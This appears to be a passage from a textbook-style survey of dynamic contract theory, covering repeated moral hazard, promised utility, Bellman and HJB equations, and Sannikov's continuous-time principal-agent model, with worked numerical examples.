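Suppose the chance of success in the second period is 0.8 if the agent works in both periods, 0.6 if the agent works only in the first, 0.5 if only in the second, and 0.3 if in neither. Working in a period lowers the agent's utility by 1, as before. Not working in the second period lowers the chance of success by 0.2, so the agent will work then only if success brings at least 5 more units of utility than failure. With a gap of 5, not working in the first period lowers the same chance by 0.3 and so reduces the agent's expected utility by 1.5,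 which is more than the 1 unit saved. The agent therefore works in the first period without any reward for the first result. The cheapest contract pays a flat 25 in the first period, then 36 for a success or 1 for a failure in the second.

This contract has no memory, yet it satisfies the inverse Euler equation. Rogerson's argument that memory is necessary relied on first-period effort having no other motivation, but here second-period pay provides one.

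Mukoyama and Şahin give the exact conditions. Write $p_{HL}$ for the chance of a second-period success after high effort and then low effort, and similarly for the other cases. The principal ignores the first result if and only if

$$\delta(p_{HH}-p_{LH})\ge p_{HH}-p_{HL}\quad\text{and}\quad \delta(p_{HL}-p_{LL})\ge p_{HH}-p_{HL}.$$

These conditions are demanding because past idleness must reduce today's output at least as much as today's idleness does. In the paper's simplest model of a worker building up skill, this holds only if skill grows by itself over time, which the paper calls unrealistic. If skill wears off instead, it can still hold when training and production compete for the worker's effort. When past idleness matters less than today's, the paper's numerical examples show that early pay depends less on early results as the effects of effort become more persistent.

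The best contract depends crucially on how past effort fades. Jarque (2008), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Effort Persistence*, assumes that the odds of each result depend on an accumulated stock of effort, of which a fraction $\rho$ survives each period, and that the cost of effort is linear. Effort today then saves the agent effort tomorrow, so each unit of the stock effectively costs $1-\delta\rho$. With a discount factor of $\delta=0.9$ and $\rho=0.5$, that is 0.55. As long as the agent never needs to run the stock down faster than it fades, the best contract is the same as in a problem without persistence but with this lower cost of effort. Pay then follows the same kind of path as in Rogerson's model, and it is never best to ignore early results.

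Mukoyama and Şahin point to Gibbons and Murphy's 1992 study of chief executives, which found that their pay responds less to the firm's share price when they are newly appointed and more as they near retirement. This fits a model in which early effort has lasting effects. But Gibbons and Murphy argued that new executives need less incentive pay because they already work hard to establish a reputation. The pay pattern alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

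## Promised utility as the record of the past

Rogerson's inverse Euler equation links wages at neighbouring dates, but the number of wages a contract has to set still doubles with every period. Economists solve this by summarising the history in one number, the agent's promised utility. This is the expected discounted utility, net of effort, that the principal still owes the agent. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the best contract in an infinitely repeated agency relationship depends on the past only through this number. Green (1987) and Thomas and Worrall's *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information* (1990) studied a related problem, in which a person privately observes a fluctuating income and reports it to an insurer.

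### Why one number is enough

In the two-period contract with memory, an agent who fails early earns 20.25 for a later success and 4 for a later failure. These wages give the agent an expected utility of 3, net of the disutility of effort. If the principal instead pays a flat wage of 9 and asks for no effort, the agent still gets 3 after an early failure, so the incentive to work in the first period is unchanged. The principal can therefore choose between the two continuations on second-period profit alone. The expected wage is 17 with effort and 9 without. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so asking for it is at least as profitable as the flat wage whenever a success is worth at least 20 more to the principal than a failure.

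The same argument works after any history. If another continuation delivers the same promise at a higher profit, the principal can switch to it without disturbing any earlier incentive. Two histories that lead to the same promise can also share one continuation, even if their results differed.

A single promised utility can summarize the past only if past effort has no effect on future results. An agent who secretly idled last period then has the same prospects as one who worked, so the same promise describes both. If the agent has lasting private information, the principal has to track a separate promise for each thing the agent might know, which a later section covers.

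The principal must keep the promise exactly, because paying more can break an earlier incentive constraint, as Koeppl (2014) explains in *Dynamic Contracts*. If the principal gave the agent 4 instead of 3 after an early failure, the total gap between early success and early failure would shrink from 2.5 to 1.5. The agent would then idle in the first period, because it would save 1 unit and lose an expected 0.6.

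An agent could also plan to idle in several periods, in patterns that depend on the results. Green's formulation rules out gains only from a single deviation. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, show that this is enough when the relationship has a last period. In any plan with several deviations, the agent behaves as agreed after the latest one, so it counts as a single deviation, and dropping it cannot hurt the agent. The same argument then removes the deviation before it, and so on back to the first.

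### The Bellman equation

Let $P(v)$ be the highest expected profit the principal can earn while owing the agent $v$. For the current period the principal chooses an effort $e$ and, for each result $x$, a wage that gives utility $u_x$ and a new promise $v_x$. Then

$$P(v)=\max_{e,\,u_x,\,v_x}\ \sum_x f_e(x)\bigl[x-c(u_x)+\delta P(v_x)\bigr]$$

subject to

$$v=\sum_x f_e(x)\bigl[u_x+\delta v_x\bigr]-h(e),$$

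$$v\ \ge\ \sum_x f_{\hat e}(x)\bigl[u_x+\delta v_x\bigr]-h(\hat e)\quad\text{for every other effort }\hat e.$$

In the first line, $x-c(u_x)$ is today's result minus the wage needed to give utility $u_x$. The term $\delta P(v_x)$ is the discounted profit the principal can still earn while owing $v_x$, and $f_e(x)$ is the probability of result $x$ under the chosen effort $e$. The second line is the promise-keeping constraint, which requires today's utility plus the discounted new promise, averaged over results and minus the disutility of effort $h(e)$, to equal what the principal owes. The third line is the incentive constraint, which requires that no other effort give the agent more utility.

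This is the single-period problem, except that the principal can now reward the agent with money today or with a larger promise. Lambert's *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, a discussion of Spear and Srivastava's article, describes the whole contract with four functions of the current promise: the effort, the wage after each result, the new promise after each result, and the principal's value. The new promise becomes the current promise in the next period, when the same functions apply.

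At the best contract, the last unit of utility costs the principal the same whether it comes as money or as a promise, so $1/u'(w_x)=-P'(v_x)$. Golosov and colleagues also show that the slope $P'(v)$ equals the expected slope next period. Together these two conditions give Rogerson's inverse Euler equation. Lambert adds that the promise stays the same at a critical level of output. A small change in effort would not alter the probability of that output, so it is not evidence about effort. When higher output is better evidence of effort, the promise rises after output above the critical level and falls after output below it.

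The principal can solve the equation backwards from the last period if that period is known. If there is no last period, $P$ appears on both sides. When utility is bounded, one can guess a function for the right-hand side, compute the left-hand side, use that as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\delta$, so 44 rounds cut it at least a hundredfold when $\delta = 0.9$. When utility is unbounded, a principal could appear to keep a promise by forever replacing it with a larger one. Golosov and colleagues therefore require checking that the discounted expected promise goes to zero. In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation, which the next section solves.

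### The running example over many periods

The worked example with square-root utility can be solved by hand. Suppose there is no discounting and a success is valuable enough for the principal to want effort in every period. Since the agent always works, it is easier to let $U$ be the total utility of wages, before subtracting effort, that the principal owes over the remaining $n$ periods. At the start, the agent's outside option requires $U=5n$.

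The principal first decides how much the current result should change the agent's total reward, which is today's utility plus promised utility. The incentive constraint is the same as in a single period, so the total is $U+0.5$ after a success and $U-2$ after a failure, regardless of how many periods remain.

The principal then spreads this total over the remaining dates. The wage is the square of its utility, so an even spread is cheapest. With a total of $T$, the agent gets $T/n$ today and a promise of the rest, at a cost of $T^2/n$ plus whatever the incentives in later periods cost. The total has a mean of $U$ and, as in the single-period contract, a variance of 1, so the average of $T^2$ is $U^2+1$. Today's incentives therefore add $1/n$ to the bill. Next period's add $1/(n-1)$, and so on down to 1 in the last period. The least expected wage bill is

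$$C_n(U)=\frac{U^2}{n}+1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n.$$

For one period and $U=5$ this gives 26, and for two periods and $U=10$ it gives 51.5, the same figures as before. The first term is the wage bill when effort is visible, and the rest is the amount that hidden effort adds to it.

The principal keeps track of $m$, the average utility per period still owed, which starts at 5. With $k$ periods left, including the current one, a success raises $m$ by $0.5/k$ and a failure lowers it by $2/k$. The principal then pays $m^2$. In a six-period contract, a failure in the first period lowers the wage from 25 to only 21.78, because the penalty is spread over all six wages. A failure in the last period lowers $m$ by the full 2 units.

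| Periods | Total extra cost of hidden effort | Extra cost per period | Utility of the last wage if every period fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.61 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 2.59 | 0.37 | −0.19 |

The formula is exact up to six periods. With seven, a run of failures would require a wage with negative utility, which is impossible because utility is the square root of the wage. The promise is already too low after six failures, when the formula leaves only 1.81 for the last period. To make the agent work in that period, the principal needs a gap of 2.5 between the utility of the wage after success and after failure. The lowest wages that provide this gap have utilities of 2.5 and 0, and their expected utility is 2, so the principal cannot promise less than 2.

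After six failures, the principal can promise 2 and pay a little less in period six, which leaves the total reward and all the earlier incentives unchanged. This repair adds less than 0.00001 to the expected wage bill, because a working agent fails six times in a row only about once in 15,600 cases. Over longer horizons, promises reach the floor more often, and the formula then gives only a lower bound on the cost.

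### Promises without an enforceable contract

In the example, each period's lowest feasible promise follows from the next period's. It is 4 with two periods left, 6 with three, and so on. Repeated games need the same kind of calculation on a larger scale. If no court enforces the agreement, players can reward each other only with better treatment in future, which they must want to carry out when the time comes. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) handle this in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* by working with the set of all equilibrium payoffs.

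Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, presents the method for equilibria in which players condition their actions only on results that everyone has seen. Start with some set $W$ of payoffs, one number per player, that might be available from tomorrow on. The players can reach a payoff $v$ today using $W$ if there is an action for each of them and a promise from $W$ for each result such that

- today's payoff, with weight $1-\delta$, and the expected promise, with weight $\delta$, add up to $v$;
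- no player gains by choosing a different action today.

Let $B(W)$ be the set of all payoffs that pass this test. Any equilibrium splits into an action today and an equilibrium from tomorrow on, so the equilibrium set $E$ satisfies $E=B(E)$. Conversely, if every payoff in $W$ passes the test using promises from $W$ itself, then every payoff in $W$ is an equilibrium payoff. Abreu and colleagues call such a set self-generating. The proof builds the strategies one step at a time. The players take the action that supports $v$, observe the result, and move to the promised payoff. That payoff is also in $W$, so it has its own action and promises, and the players can repeat the step forever.

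Levin's example is a noisy prisoners' dilemma. Each of two players gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. The players see only whether the result is good or bad. Suppose the good result has probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.4 if one does and 0.2 if neither does, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then the set containing just 0.76 and 0.49 (rounded) is self-generating. Both players cooperate when their current value is 0.76 and defect when it is 0.49. A good result moves both to 0.76 and a bad one to 0.49. A player who defects when both should cooperate gains 0.1 today on the long-run scale, but the chance of a good result falls by 0.5, which lowers the player's expected discounted future value by $0.9\times0.5\times0.27\approx0.12$.

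To find every equilibrium payoff, one starts with a set that is certainly too large and applies $B$ repeatedly. Each round removes payoffs that relied on promises removed in the round before, and the set shrinks towards $E$. If the two players always act alike and can use a public lottery, their possible payoffs form an interval from 0 to some highest value, which cannot exceed 1. To deter defection, the promise after a bad result must be at least 0.22 below the promise after a good one. Bad results occur 10 percent of the time even when both cooperate, so this lowers the expected payoff by 0.02. If the highest promise available tomorrow is $h$, the highest payoff today is $0.1+0.9h-0.02$. Starting from 1, the rounds give 0.98, 0.962, 0.946 and so on, falling to a limit of 0.8. A later section explains why the players cannot do better.

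Abreu and colleagues also found that the promises can have a "bang-bang" property, meaning that the players use only extreme points of the equilibrium set. In the example, a bad result should lower the promise from 0.8 to about 0.58. The players can do this with a lottery that starts permanent defection with probability 0.28 and otherwise leaves them at 0.8. This makes equilibria much easier to find, because the intermediate promises are no longer needed. Levin still describes finding the whole set as quite hard in general, which is one reason economists often consider only symmetric play.

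### Linear programs and lotteries

Few contracts have a formula like the one above. In 1991, Phelan and Townsend computed the best contracts with linear programs, which maximise a linear function under linear constraints. They restricted wages, efforts and promises to finite grids. The principal chooses a probability for each combination of effort, result, wage and new promise, instead of choosing one wage and one promise for each result. Expected profit, promise-keeping and the incentive constraints are all linear in these probabilities. A computer solves one program for each promise on the grid and repeats this until the values converge.

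The lotteries make the problem linear, and sometimes the principal also gains from them. In the single-period example, suppose a success is worth 25 more than a failure. The principal is then indifferent between paying an expected 26 for effort and paying 16 for none. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the agent works. On heads, the agent works and gets 25 after success and 6.25 after failure. On tails, the agent makes no effort and gets a flat wage of 20.25. The agent's expected utility is 3.5 on heads and 4.5 on tails, which averages to the required 4. The expected wage averages 20.75, compared with 21 if the principal tossed a coin between the two original contracts. The saving comes from giving the agent the same average utility from wages, 4.5, whichever way the coin falls. The agent has to agree before the toss, since an agent who saw heads would prefer the outside option.

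The drawback of linear programs is their size. With two efforts, two results, 50 wages and 50 promises, each program already has 10,000 probabilities to choose, and finer grids soon exhaust a computer's memory. Prescott (1998), in *Computing Moral-Hazard Problems Using the Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition Algorithm*, showed that the structure of these programs lets a computer break them into smaller ones and so solve much larger problems.

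### Multipliers in place of promises

Marcet and Marimon, whose work circulated from 1994 and appeared in *Econometrica* in 2019, record the past differently. The principal maximises profit plus a weight times the agent's utility, and updates the weight as the relationship goes on. The weight is built up from Lagrange multipliers, like $\lambda$ and $\mu$ in Holmström's formula. Koeppl describes it as a record of how tightly the earlier constraints were binding.

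In the running example, the best wage satisfies $1/u'(w)=\text{weight}$, so the wage is the square of half the weight. The weight starts at 10. With $k$ periods left, a success adds $1/k$ to it and a failure subtracts $4/k$. These are the terms of that formula, with $\lambda=10$ at the start and $\mu=2/k$. The weight therefore adds up all the evidence about effort so far, and early results count for less because the principal spreads their consequences over more dates. The weight gives exactly the same wages as the promise.

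With multipliers, the principal need not work out in advance which promises are feasible. Multipliers can also handle constraints that have no recursive form of their own. Golosov and colleagues give the example of an economy with many agents whose total consumption must equal the total endowment in every period. A single agent's Bellman equation cannot include this constraint, but a multiplier for each period can assign a value to the resources used at that date.

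The method is less reliable when lotteries would help. In the coin-toss example, the right weight on the agent's utility is 9. At that weight, the principal is indifferent between the contract with effort that gives the agent 3.5 and the contract without effort that gives 4.5, and no contract that delivers the promised 4 without a lottery does as well. Choosing the best contract for that weight would therefore break the promise. For this reason, Golosov and colleagues stress that the solution has to be unique at the right multiplier.

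Shen, Kübler and colleagues (2025), in *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Lotteries in Non-Convex Economies*, use this failure to find the lottery. Their algorithm picks the best contract without a lottery for the current multipliers, adjusts the multipliers according to which constraints that contract violates, and repeats. In the coin-toss example, it would switch between the two contracts, using each about half the time. They prove that the frequency of each contract converges to its probability in the best lottery.

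The computer stores only the multipliers, not a probability for every combination, and the method can also be much faster. In the worst case, its computing time grows in proportion to the number of consumption choices. The best known bound for linear programming grows roughly with the power 3.5 of that number, so doubling a fine wage grid could multiply linear programming's time by about 11. However, making the new method's answer ten times as precise takes on the order of a hundred times as long. Shen and colleagues apply the algorithm to a standard moral-hazard problem, where it closely matches linear programming on grids that both can handle, and to a taxation problem that economists had considered infeasible to compute. Each round of the Bellman equation requires solving a problem of the same form, with promises alongside wages, so the algorithm should also help with repeated contracts.

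### When the first-order approach is valid

If effort can take any value in a range, the incentive constraint is infinitely many constraints, one for each alternative effort level. The first-order approach replaces them with a single condition, that the agent gains nothing from slightly raising or lowering effort. Golosov and colleagues' recursive treatment of hidden effort assumes that this condition is sufficient, as do the results about critical output in Lambert's account.

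The first-order condition does not always ensure that the agent chooses the intended effort. Suppose effort $e$ between 0 and 1 costs the agent $e$ and produces success with probability $0.4+0.4(3e^2-2e^3)$, so that a little effort barely raises the chance of success. If the principal wants an effort of 0.6, the first-order condition requires a gap of 1.74 between the rewards for success and failure. With that gap, small changes from 0.6 make the agent worse off. But an effort of 0.6 raises the expected reward by only 0.45 relative to no effort, and it costs 0.6, so the agent makes no effort.

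With two results, the approach is valid if each extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by less than the one before and is at least as burdensome to the agent. The agent's payoff then has a single peak as effort varies. For more than two results, Rogerson showed in another 1985 article, *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, that the approach is valid if better results are relatively more likely under higher effort and the probability of falling short of any given result declines with effort at a diminishing rate. The second condition is demanding and fails even when output is effort plus bell-shaped noise.

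Repetition does not add to these conditions as long as effort affects only current output and the agent cannot save, because the agent then faces a single-period choice each time, with the total reward $u_x+\delta v_x$ in place of the wage. When the conditions fail or are hard to verify, one can still solve the problem with the first-order condition and then compute the agent's best effort under the resulting contract. If this effort matches the intended effort after every history, the contract is optimal, because dropping constraints cannot have lowered the principal's profit. Otherwise, the computed profit is an upper bound, and one has to restore the missing constraints, for instance in a linear program that compares every pair of efforts on the grid.

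## Optimal contracts in continuous time

The linear programs in the last section are large because the contract has to set a wage and a new promise for every possible result. If output arrives continuously, in very small increments, then over a short enough interval the contract only has to set the current wage and how strongly the agent's prospects respond to output. The best contract then comes from a single differential equation, and in one special case from a simple formula.

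### When pay is linear in output

The special case came first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, consider an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a given gamble does not depend on wealth. The agent works for many periods, receives a single payment $w$ at the end, and bears effort as a cost in money, $k$ in total. The agent's utility is exponential,

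$$-e^{-\rho(w-k)},$$

where $\rho>0$ measures risk aversion. Adding a fixed sum to pay multiplies this utility by a constant, so it doesn't change which effort the agent prefers.

The argument works backwards from the last period. By then, whatever the agent has earned from earlier results is a fixed sum, so the cheapest way to induce effort does not depend on the agent's record. Since the last-period scheme is the same after every record, it does not affect incentives in the period before, which is again a single-period problem. Repeating this step shows that the best contract is the sum of identical single-period schemes. Total pay is therefore a linear function of the number of times each result occurred.

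In the running example, the probability of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without. If effort costs 1 unit of money and $\rho=0.1$, the agent works if a success pays 2.45 more than a failure. Over ten periods, the principal pays a fixed sum plus 2.45 for each success, regardless of the order in which successes occur.

If the principal sees only a coarser total, such as profit, pay is linear in that total. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that the principal can find the best contract as if choosing only among linear rules in a single-period problem. Suppose effort $a$ adds $a$ to output per unit of time and costs $\tfrac12 ca^2$, and noise has variance $\sigma^2$. An agent who keeps a share $\beta$ of output chooses $a=\beta/c$ and bears risk that costs $\tfrac12\rho\beta^2\sigma^2$. The best share is

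$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\rho c\sigma^2}.$$

With $\rho=c=\sigma=1$, the agent keeps half of any extra output.

Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the linearity of the optimal contract partly to the agent's freedom to adjust effort as output accumulates, which lets the agent exploit complicated schemes. Mirrlees showed that a harsh penalty for very bad output can approach the first best, but his agent chooses effort only once. An agent who watches output accumulate could slack while the total is safely above the penalty level and work only when it gets close, much as Radner's agent coasts after meeting a quota. Under a linear contract, an extra unit of output is worth the same to the agent at every moment.

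The result depends on the absence of wealth effects. If past success made the agent more tolerant of risk, or raised the pay needed to compensate for effort, the best contract for the next period would depend on past performance. The result also requires that the agent can bear unlimited losses, because a linear contract sets no minimum pay. Edmans and Gabaix obtain equally simple contracts without exponential utility, normally distributed noise or continuous time, provided the agent acts after observing the noise in each period.

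### How promised utility moves

Sannikov (2007), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, studies an agent for whom wealth does matter. The relationship has no fixed end, and the principal, who can commit to any contract, pays the agent continuously. Total output $X_t$ up to time $t$ follows

$$dX_t=A_t\,dt+\sigma\,dZ_t.$$

Here $A_t$ is the agent's hidden effort, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $Z_t$ is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Over a short interval $dt$, output changes by $A_t\,dt$ plus a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\,dt$.

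The agent consumes the wage $C_t\ge 0$ as it arrives and gets utility $u(C_t)-h(A_t)$, where $h$ is the disutility of effort and $u(0)=h(0)=0$. The marginal utility of money falls toward zero as the wage grows, while each unit of effort lowers utility by at least a fixed positive amount. Both parties discount the future at rate $r$.

Let $W_t$ be the agent's promised utility, scaled like a flow, so that a constant utility of 0.5 forever is worth 0.5. It follows

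$$dW_t=r\bigl(W_t-u(C_t)+h(A_t)\bigr)dt+rY_t\bigl(dX_t-A_t\,dt\bigr).$$

In the first term, the principal's promise to the agent works like a debt. It grows at the interest rate $r$, falls as the agent enjoys the wage, and rises to compensate for effort. The second term changes the promise when output differs from its expected value, and the coefficient $Y_t$ sets how strongly the promise responds. If the agent works as agreed, the difference is pure noise and averages zero.

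All of the agent's incentives come from $Y_t$. Raising effort by one unit raises output by one unit per unit of time, which adds $rY_t$ to the promise. The agent therefore chooses the effort $a$ that maximises $Y_ta-h(a)$. If effort varies smoothly, this gives $Y_t=h'(a)$, so the principal must make the promise more sensitive to output to get more effort. Sannikov proves that an effort plan is optimal for the agent exactly when it maximises $Y_ta-h(a)$ at almost every moment, so the agent can't do better by slacking now and working later.

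Working in continuous time avoids much of the trouble with the first-order approach. The agent's expected reward is linear in effort at each moment, so the first-order condition is sufficient whenever the disutility of effort is convex.

By the martingale representation theorem for Brownian motion, every contract based on the output record generates a promise that follows this law of motion for some $Y_t$. The law therefore does not restrict the principal to a special class of contracts.

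### The equation for profit

Let $F(W)$ be the highest profit the principal can earn while owing $W$, on the same flow scale. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation:

$$rF(W)=\max_{a>0,\;c\ge0}\Bigl\{r(a-c)+rF'(W)\bigl(W-u(c)+h(a)\bigr)+\tfrac12r^2\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F''(W)\Bigr\}.$$

The term $a-c$ is expected output minus the wage. The middle term is the effect of the promise's drift on profit, where $F'(W)$ is the rate at which profit changes as the promise grows. In the last term, $\gamma(a)$ is the smallest sensitivity $Y$ that induces effort $a$. Exposing the agent to risk makes the promise fluctuate, which lowers expected profit because $F$ is concave ($F''(W)<0$).

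As in discrete time, the optimal wage satisfies $1/u'(c)=-F'(W)$ whenever the wage is positive, and the inverse Euler equation follows. The optimal effort maximizes expected output minus the cost of compensating the agent for effort and for risk.

The equation has many solutions, and boundary conditions select the right one. The principal can always retire the agent, allowing zero effort and paying a constant $c$ forever. This gives the agent $u(c)$ and the principal a profit of $F_0(u(c))=-c$. The curve $F$ must start at $F(0)=0$ and meet the retirement curve at some promise $W_{gp}$ with the same height and the same slope:

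$$F(W_{gp})=F_0(W_{gp}),\qquad F'(W_{gp})=F_0'(W_{gp}).$$

Economists call the second equality smooth pasting. The subscript stands for "golden parachute", a generous payment on leaving.

A computer can find the solution by trial and error on a single number, the curve's slope at zero. The curve crosses the retirement curve if the slope is too low and never comes back to it if the slope is too high. At the right slope, the two curves just touch. This takes far less computation than solving a large linear program for every promise on a grid, although Sannikov notes that the linear programs can handle a wider range of problems.

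### A computed example

Sannikov computes the contract for $u(c)=\sqrt c$, $h(a)=0.5a^2+0.4a$, $r=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$. Retiring the agent with utility $W$ costs $W^2$, and inducing effort $a$ requires a sensitivity of $a+0.4$. Solving the equation gives approximately the following values.

| Promised utility | Principal's profit | Wage | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.65 |
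| 0.34 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Just below 0.96 | −0.92 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Profit rises with the promise, peaking at about 0.13, and then falls. The principal starts the promise at the peak even if the agent would accept a contract worth nothing, so the agent earns a rent. A lower starting promise would save money but would be too close to zero, where the relationship ends.

Below the peak, in what Sannikov calls the probationary range, the agent works for no pay. Paying nothing makes the promise rise as fast as possible, away from the point where the relationship ends. The agent accepts this because good results lead to a paid job and eventually a pension.

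As the promise grows, effort drops from 0.8 to about 0.63, recovers slightly near the profit peak, and then declines. A larger promise makes it more expensive to compensate the agent for effort, but it can reduce the cost of exposing the agent to risk.

The principal would not sign a contract that promised the agent more than about 0.34, because the principal's expected profit would be negative. But an agent who starts below that level and does well rises above it, and from then on the principal expects to lose money. The contract therefore relies heavily on the principal's commitment to it.

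Sannikov also simulates a population of identical agents who start with the highest promised utility at which the principal breaks even. More of them retire because their promised utility reaches its upper limit than because it falls to zero. Over time, incomes become more unequal and average effort falls. Sannikov links this to evidence that more unequal countries grow more slowly, but the simulation alone is weak support for that link, since growth and inequality are connected in many other ways.

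### Retirement at both ends

The agent must retire when the promised value of the contract reaches zero. An agent can always idle and collect whatever wages arrive, so any chance of future pay is worth more than zero. A promised value of zero therefore means the agent will never be paid again and has no reason to work.

At the upper retirement point, the principal retires the agent because a rich agent is expensive to motivate. With square-root utility, an extra unit of utility costs $2\sqrt c$ in money, which is about 1.9 at that point. The first small amount of effort reduces the agent's utility by 0.4 per unit of output, so compensating him for it takes about 0.77 units of money per unit of output. This would still be worthwhile if the principal did not also have to compensate the agent for risk, which is unavoidable because inducing even a little effort requires a sensitivity of at least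 0.4. Without compensation for risk, the principal would keep the agent working up to a promised utility of 1.25.

In Sannikov's model, the agent works until retiring for good. The principal could avoid retirement at both ends by letting the agent stop work for a while and return, but this is never optimal.

These patterns weaken as the parties become more patient. When $r$ is close to zero, the promise barely drifts, effort stays near its first-best level, and profit approaches the first best. The remaining loss is approximately

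$$\tfrac12\,r\,\alpha^2\sigma^2R,$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent's effective share of extra output and $R$ is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion at the current wage. This has the same form as the cost of risk under Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear contract. It also shrinks in proportion to $r$, in line with the rate that Sugaya and Wolitzky found for smooth frontiers. Sannikov concludes that studying only very patient agents reveals little about how wages and effort change over a career.

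### Outside options, replacement and promotion

The same differential equation covers other employment conditions. Only the curve of alternatives changes, and with it the points where the relationship ends.

If the agent can quit for a job worth $\tilde W$, the contract ends when the agent's promised value falls to $\tilde W$ instead of zero, and the principal then earns nothing more. If the principal can replace the agent with someone who brings a profit of $D$, the principal's profit from retiring the agent rises by $D$ at every promised value. When all candidates are identical, $D$ is the highest profit from a new contract minus the cost of replacement.

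To model promotion, suppose the principal can pay $K$ to train the agent, which multiplies the output from each unit of effort by $\theta$ but may give the agent better outside offers. One first solves the equation for a trained agent, then lowers the resulting profit curve by $K$ and includes it among the alternatives for the untrained agent. Sannikov's example uses $\theta=1.25$ and $K=0.1$. The principal delays promotion until the value promised to the agent is high enough, because training is expensive and makes the agent harder to retain.

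Sannikov compares these cases with the basic contract at the same positive wage. Pay is "backloaded" when the current wage is low relative to what the agent expects later.

| Change | Timing of pay | Effort | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can quit | More backloaded | Lower | More through current pay |
| Principal can replace the agent | Either direction | Higher | More through future prospects |
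| Principal can promote the agent | More backloaded | Higher | More through future prospects |

The agent's outside option limits how far the principal can lower the promise, so current pay has to provide more of the incentive. Sannikov suggests that similar reasoning may explain why piece rates worked so well at the auto glass company Lazear studied, where dismissals and promotions may have mattered little. Junior academics, by contrast, work mainly for promotion and rarely receive piece rates.

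### When a rich agent retires

Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?*, find gaps in Sannikov's proof. Sannikov assumes without proof that the profit curve meets the retirement curve at a finite promise. Possamaï and Touzi treat the principal's problem rigorously, prove that it has exactly one suitable solution, and confirm that an agent with poor alternatives can earn a rent. They also conclude that a golden parachute exists only in certain cases.

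There is an exception when the first bit of effort causes the agent almost no disutility. The principal then gains from inducing some effort however rich the agent is, so the agent never reaches the upper retirement point. Sannikov's assumptions rule this case out by setting a minimum disutility for each unit of effort.

Another exception arises when effort is too expensive. With square-root utility and $h(a)=\tfrac12ka^2+ba$, there is no golden parachute if

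$$4r\sigma^2kb\ge1.$$

In this case the principal never asks for effort, so the agent has no employment to retire from. With Sannikov's parameters the value is 0.16, and the agent retires at the top. The initial cost of effort $b$ would have to rise from 0.4 to 2.5 to rule out employment.

Possamaï and Touzi also plot an example in which the profit curve seems to approach the retirement curve without touching it, but a separate argument in Sannikov's appendix shows that the curves must eventually meet. Utility in the example is $c^{2/3}$, and the first unit of effort costs 0.01. Once an extra unit of money is worth less than 0.01 units of utility, compensating the agent for a unit of output costs more than that output is worth. This happens here at a promise of about 4,444, which may lie far beyond the plotted range. When both parties discount at the same rate and effort has a minimum cost,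 Sannikov's conclusion about rich agents therefore seems to hold wherever employment is worthwhile.

When the principal and agent have different discount rates, the best pension falls over time if the agent is more impatient and rises if the principal is. With square-root utility, a principal whose discount rate is half or one and a half times the agent's can save a quarter of the cost of a constant pension by varying it this way. Possamaï and Touzi prove that greater impatience does not change the basic form of the contract, although Sannikov had suggested that an impatient agent might take breaks instead of retiring permanently.

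No optimal contract exists when the principal is much more impatient than the agent, which in the square-root case means a discount rate at least twice the agent's. The principal can then promise enormous payments in the very distant future, which the agent values highly and the principal discounts almost entirely. By delaying them further, the principal can get arbitrarily close to maximum effort at no cost.

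### A general method

Sannikov's approach also applies to contracts that end at a fixed date $T$ with a single payment, which may depend on the whole path of output. Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2015) turn his approach into a general method in *Dynamic programming approach to Principal-Agent problems*.

Suppose first that the agent controls only average output, and ignore discounting. If the final payment gives the agent utility $\xi$, promised utility must satisfy

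$$dW_t=Y_t\,dX_t-\max_a\{Y_ta-h(a)\}\,dt,\qquad W_T=\xi.$$

This is a backward stochastic differential equation. The end value $\xi$ is known, and we solve for the starting value $W_0$ and the sensitivities $Y_t$ that lead to it, where $Y_t$ can depend only on what has happened by date $t$. An ordinary stochastic differential equation instead starts from a known value and runs forward. The solution gives the agent's whole response to the contract, since $W_0$ is the contract's value to the agent and $Y_t$ determines effort.

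The principal can then choose $W_0$ and a rule for $Y_t$, run the equation forward, and make the payment that gives the agent utility $W_T$. This replaces choosing a payment for every possible path and working out the agent's response. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that every admissible contract can be represented this way, so the principal loses nothing by doing so. The principal's problem becomes a standard one in stochastic control, with the agent's promised utility as a state variable. The solution may still be hard to compute, or not smooth enough to yield an explicit contract.

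### When the agent controls risk

An agent such as a portfolio manager chooses how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. The principal can measure that risk by adding up the squares of very small changes in output, which gives its variance. The contract of Cvitanić and colleagues therefore has a second sensitivity, $\Gamma_t$, which sets how the agent's pay responds to realised variance. To show that the principal needs no other kind of contract, they use second-order backward equations, which track the agent's value under every level of risk the agent might choose.

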